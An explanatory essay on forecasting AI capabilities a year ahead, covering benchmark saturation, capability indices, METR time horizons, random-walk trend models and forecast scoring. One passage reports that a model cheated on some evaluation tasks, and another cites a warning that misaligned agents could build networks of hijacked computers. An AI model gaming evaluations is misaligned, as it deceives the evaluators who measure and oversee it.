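# Predicting AI capabilities nine to twelve months ahead

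## What a forecast one year ahead has to get right

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then from practice on tasks. They now write software, solve mathematical problems and operate other programs for users. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the *frontier models*, whose general performance is at or near the best of their time. Some forecasters ask when such models will surpass people at everything, which may stay unknown for years, while others ask what next autumn's models will be able to do. The second kind of forecast has a short *lead time*, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, so anyone can soon check who was right.

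Hardly anybody disputes that models will improve over nine to twelve months. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* puts it this way: "We all know that AI is improving. But no one knows how quickly". A forecast that models will improve is therefore of almost no use. A useful forecast has to include a claim that informed people might get wrong.

### Five parts of a forecast

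A prediction about next year's models can contain up to five separate claims:

1. The direction of change. Will models get better at a given kind of task?
2. The overall rate. How much general ability will the best models gain over the year?
3. The score on a named *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. "At least 60% on this test by 31 December" is a claim of this kind.
4. Which ability jumps, and by what technique.
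5. The date and maker of a release. Which company will have the leading model, and when will it come out?

A forecaster can get the direction of AI progress right and the rate wrong, because the direction has stayed the same for years while the rate has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on a broad index of ability grew almost twice as fast as before. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, concluded from internal data that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

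Knowing the overall rate of improvement is also not enough to predict which abilities will improve. When Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the score on one coding benchmark rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, while the score on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Someone who had predicted the general improvement exactly would still have had little reason to expect such a large gain in robot control. The same month, OpenAI published a graph of how well its successive models predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which height on the graph. That claim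 is too sweeping to check, but predicting a smooth overall curve is indeed different from predicting which skills will appear along it.

Releases are a separate matter because they depend on company schedules and commercial decisions as well as research. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely cited ranking in mid-November. Within days, OpenAI also released a new model.

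### Measures of ability

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law. Guessing scores 25%. In 2020 the *state of the art*, the best score any model had reached by that date, was 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results. The benchmark had reached *saturation*, the stage at which the best models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them.

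In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is by comparing the best score with the fifth best on each of 60 language benchmarks. They divided the gap by its standard error to get R, then computed exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small enough to be noise. The result was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count depends on how the formula handles test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of 10,000 questions as though it had only 100. With the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category of saturation, but they keep nearly the same order, so the ranking is less sensitive to this choice than the headline figure of "nearly half".

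A test that is hard in January may be useless to a forecaster by December. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks usually last one to three years. High scores also measure ability less precisely. In a toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a mid-range score determines a model's general ability to within 0.75 points on Epoch's index, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

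Percentages also have the drawback that equal rises in score can reflect different gains in ability. Going from 94% to 99% takes a much larger gain than going from 50% to 55%. Statisticians often convert a score p into its *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% are about evenly spaced. Measured this way, Fable 5.2's gain in robot control was still about 2.7 times its gain in coding, although scores rise faster with ability on some benchmarks than on others.

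A *capability index* corrects for that too. It is a single number for a model's general ability, estimated from many benchmarks at once, and the main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness with which scores rise, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The log-odds of the score are then simply α_b (C_m − D_b), a straight line in ability. Nobody observes C, D or α directly. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores together, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, assumes nothing about how ability grows over time.

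The method works because many models have taken several of the same tests. GPT-4, in March 2023, scored 92% on a set of school word problems and 1% on a mock version of a contest for strong high-school students. GPT-5, in August 2025, scored 91% on the mock contest and 27% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems. Since both contest scores lie near an end of the range, the contest alone would show only that GPT-5 is far better, not by how much. Models in between, with scores in the middle, make it possible to estimate the gap. Epoch AI fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Only the differences between values are meaningful, and because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, even an old model's value can shift a little.

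METR's measure, the *time horizon*, uses more familiar units. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is estimated. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs the model six times on every task, fits a logistic curve of success against length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks between 90 minutes and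 three hours long, it solved about a third on every run and failed another third on every run.

Time horizon estimates for frontier models have become very imprecise. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. For Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, Lee cites an estimate of 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June, and its result ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted those runs, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Some analysts instead infer the newest models' time horizons from index scores, using the rule of thumb that a five-point increase in ECI corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. Naam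 reproduces one such estimate, of 30 to 40 hours, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. This method fills the gap, but it tests a forecast against the index rather than against measured time horizons.

### Scoring a forecast

Before anyone can score a forecast, the forecaster has to specify which version of the test, whose results and what date will count. Even small omissions can affect the scoring. A survey about 2025 that Epoch AI helped to analyse asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question could no longer be scored. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, Epoch raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

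For a quantity such as a score, a good forecaster gives an *interval*, say "between 55% and 75%, with 80% confidence". One miss proves little, but across many 80% intervals, about four in five should contain the outcome. A forecaster whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen has good *calibration*. Calibration is not enough, because an interval can be so wide that it excludes almost nothing, and of two calibrated forecasters, the one with narrower intervals knows more.

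The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters answer three invented questions about the coming year.

| Question | Outcome | First forecaster | Squared gap | Second forecaster | Squared gap |
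|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the best score on a given maths test pass 60%? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| Will a given company release a new flagship model by June? | No (0) | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Will the leading model on a given index have public weights? | No (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Brier score | | | 0.137 | | 0.333 |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% on two questions and on the wrong side on one. The second scored worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The rule also favors honest forecasts, since someone who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

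### Two baselines

A forecast's score means little without something to compare it with. A *baseline forecast* is a simple forecast that a better method has to beat. The simplest is "no change", which can be hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, cites a finding that across several businesses half of the forecasts did no better than assuming the last value would persist. AI capabilities are almost certain to improve, so beating "no change" shows little skill. A harder baseline is "the trend continues", which adds the average past change to the latest value.

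To show special insight, a forecast for 2026 had to come closer to the outcome than two simple predictions: that nothing would change, and that the trend would continue. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives the figures for both in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The longest measured time horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, so predicting no change meant predicting about five hours at the end of the year. Time horizons on software tasks had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would give 20 hours, so predicting that the trend would continue meant predicting somewhat less than 20 hours.

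A forecast also depends on which trend it extends. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. Starting from five hours, those rates lead to 15 hours or 50 hours after a year. Whatever the method, the trend has to be chosen before the result is known, because a critic who picks it afterward can make almost any forecaster look foolish or wise. One remedy is a *back-test*, in which an analyst hides the later data and checks what each method would have predicted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does something similar, comparing candidate curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit.

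Forecasters often express the comparison as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the baseline's. Against always saying 50%, the first forecaster in the table has a skill score of 0.45 and the second has −0.33. Both would probably score lower against a good trend line.

### Why nine to twelve months

Most of the models that a one-year forecast covers do not exist yet, whereas a forecast for next month is largely about models that companies have already trained. Between November 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI alone went through nine version numbers, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2, which launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). A forecaster looking a year ahead has to allow for several generations, each of which may bring a new technique, so errors can grow larger than they would over a month.

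However, people who must prepare for the models cannot wait for them. Companies commit money to computers and staff in advance, safety teams need tests ready before the ability to be tested arrives, and governments move even more slowly. The first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) had concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one edition a year was too few, and had issued an update.

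In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create persistent networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He used this warning to argue for slowing AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November, The National reported, he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. The company would extend the delay if safety or security progress fell short by January.

 

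The same essay asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to train its successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports this proposal alongside the company's own delay. The value of such a wait depends on the overall rate of progress, so a legislator needs to know more than that models will improve. If time horizons triple in a year, they grow by about 31% in 90 days; if they grow tenfold, by about 76%.

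## Why the direction is easier to predict than the size of a change

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since found that many other products, from beer to solar panels, also improve at a roughly steady percentage rate. The researchers mostly track cost per unit, one of the few measures that such different products share. They also estimate how wrong a trend line is likely to be, which the line alone doesn't show.

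### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*. If y_t is the logarithm in year t, then

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with mean 0 and standard deviation K. Because y is a logarithm, equal steps are equal percentage changes. A falling cost has a negative drift and a growing quantity, such as a time horizon, has a positive one, but the mathematics is the same. The forecast for τ years ahead is

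y_t + μ̂τ,

where μ̂ is the average of the last m yearly changes. This is the "trend continues" baseline, now with a theory of its errors.

If you fit a straight line to the whole record, shocks are temporary and the forecast returns to the line, whereas in a random walk shocks are permanent. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used fitted lines. Solar costs had recently risen above the line, so the paper's solar forecast began with a sharp drop in the first year. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value is more accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

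The forecast's error has two parts. New shocks arrive each year and add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake τ times. The total error variance is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, so the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33.

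If a forecaster estimates the drift from five past changes, the error in that estimate adds only a fifth as much variance to a one-year forecast as the new shock does. In a ten-year forecast, it adds twice as much as the shocks do. A longer record therefore greatly improves long-range forecasts, but most of the error in a one-year forecast comes from events that have not happened yet.

### What the back-tests found

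Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. For each past year in the other 53 records, they estimated the drift from the five latest changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula implies. They also shrank as the record lengthened, up to 16 changes, the longest record in the main comparison.

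However, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched the larger errors by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year. A carry-over of 0.63 fits the errors, but estimates from the individual records average only about 0.25, so some of the extra error may have another cause, such as changes in the trend.

The back-tests also leave out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Because Farmer and Lafond chose the other 53 by looking at complete records, the back-tests are better evidence about the size of errors than about how often a forecaster would get the direction wrong.

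Nagy and colleagues had earlier compared six formulas on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, generalized so that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers removed it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

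*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when either Wright's law or Moore's law overshoots, the other usually overshoots by a similar amount. Agreement between two methods is weak evidence if both rely on the same history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that forecasters can gain confidence when independent trends in computation, benchmark scores and time horizons converge. But all three trends come from the same few companies and models, so they are far from independent.

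### Drift against noise

The chance of getting the direction wrong depends on the ratio of drift to noise. The logarithm of transistor cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with noise (K) of 0.24. In the random-walk model, the central forecast for the next year is a fall of 39%, and the chance of a rise is only about 2%. Yet the 80% interval runs from a fall of 17% to a fall of 56%, so the size of the fall could vary by a factor of about three.

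Solar modules had a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, so for them even the direction is uncertain one year ahead. Over longer lead times the drift builds up steadily while the shocks partly cancel. Using the carry-over of 0.63, the model gives these results for a forecast made in 2013:

| Lead time | Chance that solar modules cost more than in 2013 | 80% interval: central forecast multiplied or divided by |
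|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 8% | 2.5 |
| 17 years (2030) | 5% | 3.8 |

Farmer and Lafond give the 5% figure themselves. As lead time grows, the direction becomes more certain and the size less certain.

Fast improvement alone does not make the direction of change easy to predict, because the faster-improving technologies in these data were also noisier. DNA sequencing had the steepest drift, −0.84, but its K was 0.83, so its cost had about a one-in-six chance of rising in any given year. AI forecasters have an advantage regardless of skill, because the state of the art is the best result so far, which can stay the same but cannot get worse.

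### The same progress on two scales

The longest time horizon was five hours in January 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year and reach 16 hours, or two working days. If it doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold and reach 40 hours, a full working week. METR's measured doubling times range from about three months to about seven, depending on the years and tasks included. The time horizon grows in both forecasts, but the second forecast is 2.4 times the first.

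Noise widens the range further. Suppose the seven-month trend is correct and K is 0.5, so a typical yearly shock multiplies or divides the result by 1.65. The chance of no growth is then below 1%, but the 80% interval runs from about 9 to 31 hours. The chance of no growth would reach 10% only if a typical shock were a factor of 2.5.

The size of a change in a percentage score also depends on the starting score. A gain of 2 in log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4. The table shows how gains of 1, 2 and 3 in log-odds change three starting scores.

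| Starting score | Gain of 1 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 98.5% | 99.4% |

A year of steady progress can look different on each of the three benchmarks. With a gain of 2, the hardest seems to have barely moved, the middle one has risen sharply, and the easiest seems to have levelled off. The size of forecasting errors also depends on the benchmark. If the gain could be anything from 1 to 3, the middle benchmark's final score is uncertain by 29 percentage points and the easiest one's by about three. Someone who forecasts a nearly solved benchmark will therefore look more accurate without knowing any more about the rate of progress.

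Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames some of his low forecasts on this effect. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, a gain of about 3.2 in log-odds. The same gain would have raised a score of 1% to only about 19%.

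### Changes in the trend

The random-walk formula assumes a constant drift. If the drift changes just after the forecast, the resulting error grows in proportion to lead time, and later shocks can't be expected to cancel it. Such a change occurred in April 2024, when the rate of AI progress nearly doubled. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight-line forecast made five months later would still have been slightly too low for the following year.

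Forecasters could watch for breaks and switch trends when they find one. In simulations for the same paper, a doubling of the rate usually became detectable within two to three months at moderate noise levels. But when nothing had changed, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained an acceleration and the method detected every one, about 60% of its alarms would be false. Waiting for more data would reduce the false alarms but use up much of a nine-month lead time.

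In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last, and often forecast a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so these forecasts were too low. Forecasting a middle value is a sensible way to limit the worst error, but if only the two trends are plausible, the actual rate is unlikely to be near that value. For example, the midpoint between 3.3-fold and eightfold growth on a logarithmic scale is about fivefold.

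### Steps and dates

AI capabilities may improve smoothly inside the companies, but the public state of the art advances only when a better model is released. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the longest measured time horizon from about five hours to about 12. Any smooth trend would have given nearly the same forecast for the end of January as for the end of February, but the actual values differed by more than a factor of two.

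The size of this error depends on how often the lead changes. If time horizons grow eightfold a year and a new leader appears every six months, each leader's time horizon is 2.8 times the previous one's, so a model released a week after the deadline can throw an otherwise good forecast off by that factor. With a new leader every two months, the factor is only 1.4. Some measurements are also late or missing, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some models, including GPT-5.5. The highest of several noisy measurements also tends to be too high, because the leader's score is often partly luck.

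A single large jump is easy to confuse with a change in the trend. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that explanation fails once the company's unreleased models are included. The difference matters for forecasts because progress would return to its earlier rate after a single jump but stay faster if the trend had steepened.

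When a question asks for a date, uncertainty about the rate of progress becomes uncertainty about time. Going from five-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is 21 months if each doubling takes seven months and 12 months if each takes four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives a similar example: week-long projects become possible in the late 2020s on the long-run trend, and in late 2026 or early 2027 on the recent one. The range of dates is also lopsided. A rate midway between the two, measured in doublings per year, gives about 15 months, which is three months later than the fast trend and six months earlier than the slow one.

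The choice of threshold determines how hard such a question is. If the time horizon starts at five hours, it would pass eight hours within a year on either trend, so predicting whether it will do so requires little more than knowing the direction. It would pass 20 hours only on the faster trend. Noise makes the date even less certain, though it doesn't necessarily change the central estimate. Farmer and Lafond considered a hypothetical case in which solar modules start at three times the cost of a rival product whose cost has no trend. Whether the rival's cost was steady or volatile, the chance that solar was cheaper reached 50% after about 11 years.

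### Where the model fits AI badly

METR's record starts with GPT-2, from 2019, but the faster trend in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts only in April 2024. That trend covers fewer than three yearly changes, and with three or fewer the formula gives no finite value for the expected squared error. Measuring every quarter would improve the estimate of the noise but barely improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last values.

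Curves of different shapes can also fit a short record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and later levels off. METR objects that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that with only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The paper's fitting method makes this worse because it minimizes squared errors in the time horizon itself rather than in its logarithm, so the few latest models dominate the result. For a forecast one year ahead, the shape matters mainly if the leveling-off is about to begin. It had not begun by May 2026, when Claude Mythos became the first model with a time horizon above 16 hours.

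Farmer and Lafond worried that their units changed over time, since a television set today is a better product than one from decades ago. AI measures change much faster. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. These were the two largest revisions, and together they raised the estimated improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 from 16-fold to 59-fold, though neither model had changed. The Decoder reports that even the enlarged set has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were getting harder to measure.

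Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and estimated how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth from GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes to the first horizons of around an hour may have required little gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result gives reason to doubt that steady exponential growth in this measure reflects a steady rate of progress.

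The deepest problem is that AI now helps to develop AI. In the random-walk model, the drift stays the same however advanced the technology becomes, but better AI models may speed up work on their successors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Something that used to double every year would grow 2.5-fold a year at the low end of METR's range and eightfold at the high end.

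Well-informed people foresaw the acceleration but not its size. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who has access to the internal data, wrote in response to METR's study that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

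If this feedback is strong, errors will grow faster with lead time than τ + τ²/m. In a random walk, a year of unusually fast growth raises the level but does not change later growth. With feedback, it also raises the next year's growth rate, so shocks compound. A shortage of computing power or data could weaken the effect. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and, as Infobae reports, it has no confidence in that conclusion.

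## Extending the trend lines of public measurements

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without a theory of why AI improves, by fitting a line to past measurements and extending it. In the random-walk model, most of the error in a one-year forecast comes from new shocks. The record of actual AI forecasts suggests that the choice of which past years to fit causes at least as much error.

### Averages and single tasks

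David Owen ran an early test in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using BIG-Bench, a collection of hundreds of varied tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that the amount of computation used in training predicts a model's overall score, but not its score on an individual task.

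An average over many tasks can be easier to forecast than a single task because independent errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 100 tasks each have an independent error of 15 percentage points, the forecast of their average has an error of 1.5. Averaging does not reduce an error shared by every task, such as one caused by a change in the overall rate of progress. Forecasts of averages should therefore go wrong mainly when the trend changes.

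Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed that models' scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The *first principal component*, the weighted average of these scores that captures the most variation between models, accounts for nearly 80% of that variation, and the first three components together account for about 97%. Within a family of similarly trained models, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation.

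A model's position on these few scales also predicts its scores on other tests. Using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. But the method requires the new model's scores on ordinary tests, so it can't predict the abilities of a model that hasn't been built yet.

Pimpale and colleagues added the missing step, a straight line from release date to general ability. They compared six methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly, and others first predict general ability, measured by either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next. They then added that group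 to the data and repeated the test. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models on six benchmarks.

| Method | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from a model's release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. The errors in these tests are probably smaller than those of a one-year forecast, since some of the test periods lasted only two months.

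### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025 the same researchers forecast agents' benchmark scores about 11 months ahead. They used Elo ratings as an intermediate measure because nearly every leading model had one and companies had mostly stopped disclosing training computation. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, they predicted that a model in a simple standard setup would reach 54% and that the best public setup, with prompts and tools adapted to the benchmark, would reach 87%.

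*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists dated scores on this benchmark. The highest before February 2026 is 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best setup was about ten points too high. At the time of the forecast, the best public agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%, so a forecast of "no change" would have been about 15 points too low. In log-odds, the forecast implied a gain of 1.4 and the actual gain was 0.7, so the two errors are equal. The list mixes companies' own results with independent ones, and a more carefully tuned agent might have scored higher, so the size of the forecast's error is uncertain. It is still surprising that the forecast was too high, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low, as it ignored the new reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer.

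They also forecast that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. The forecast would have looked poor in January and excellent three months later. In Kaliaperumal's list, the odds of solving a problem rose 3.4-fold in the 13 months to November 2025 and then almost tenfold in the next eight months. A line through the whole period gives growth of 5.8-fold a year, which fits neither part well.

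The same method produced a forecast of little use when it had less data. Pimpale and colleagues had scores from only eight models for RE-Bench, a set of research tasks in machine learning. Their central estimate was that AI would match human experts in December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### How METR fits its trend

Scores on a single benchmark have a floor and a ceiling, and a trend soon reaches one of them. METR's time horizon delays this by combining tasks of very different lengths. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

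Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, express a model's chance of success at a task as

σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The researchers found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. A typical model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would therefore succeed at about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric, at about 20% of five-hour tasks.

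The trend comes from separately fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons against release dates. For frontier models from 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's time horizon, because a sample of tasks that is unusually hard for AI would lower every model's time horizon but change the slope little. As a check, they left out the shortest tasks and fitted only the models from 2023 on, and the resulting line agreed with the trend since 2019.

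Kwa and colleagues also saw signs of a faster trend. OpenAI's o3, which a later version of the paper includes, had a time horizon of 110 minutes, well above the long-run line. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it included only seven frontier models. They expected the largest errors in their forecasts to come from future changes in the trend and from uncertainty about whether the tasks resemble real work, with noise in the data mattering less.

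### Nine and twelve months after the paper

In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 56 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table extends both trends from that value and compares the projections with the longest time horizons METR had measured nine and twelve months later. For the faster trend, it uses a doubling time of four months, the middle of the range.

| Forecast made in March 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
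|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 2.3 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 4.4 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Longest measured time horizon | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The slow trend's prediction was too low by a factor of two at nine months and almost four at twelve. The fast trend's prediction was nearly exact at nine months and too low by a factor of 1.6 at twelve. Most of the difference between the two dates comes from the release of Opus 4.6 in February. For March 2026, a doubling time of three months would have given 15 hours and a doubling time of five months would have given five hours, so the measured value lies inside the range for the faster trend.

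The measurements were less decisive at the time than they look in the table. METR first gave Opus 4.5 an interval of 1.8 to 21 hours, which includes the forecasts from both trends. The interval narrowed to between 2.8 and 12 hours, which excludes the slow trend's forecast, only after METR enlarged its task set in January. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. That is about 15 months of progress even on the fast trend, so a forecast could be wrong by a year's progress and still fall within the interval.

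Whether a model is above the trend also depends on the required success rate. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the recent trend at 50% success, but on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. The jump in February 2026 was therefore ordinary progress by the stricter standard.

### Version 1.1 and the choice of years

METR also refitted the trend with version 1.1, the enlarged task set, but kept the earlier estimates for the oldest models. The last column starts from the five-hour time horizon of January 2026 and extends each version 1.1 trend by a year.

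| Models in the fit | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 | Forecast for January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 35 hours |
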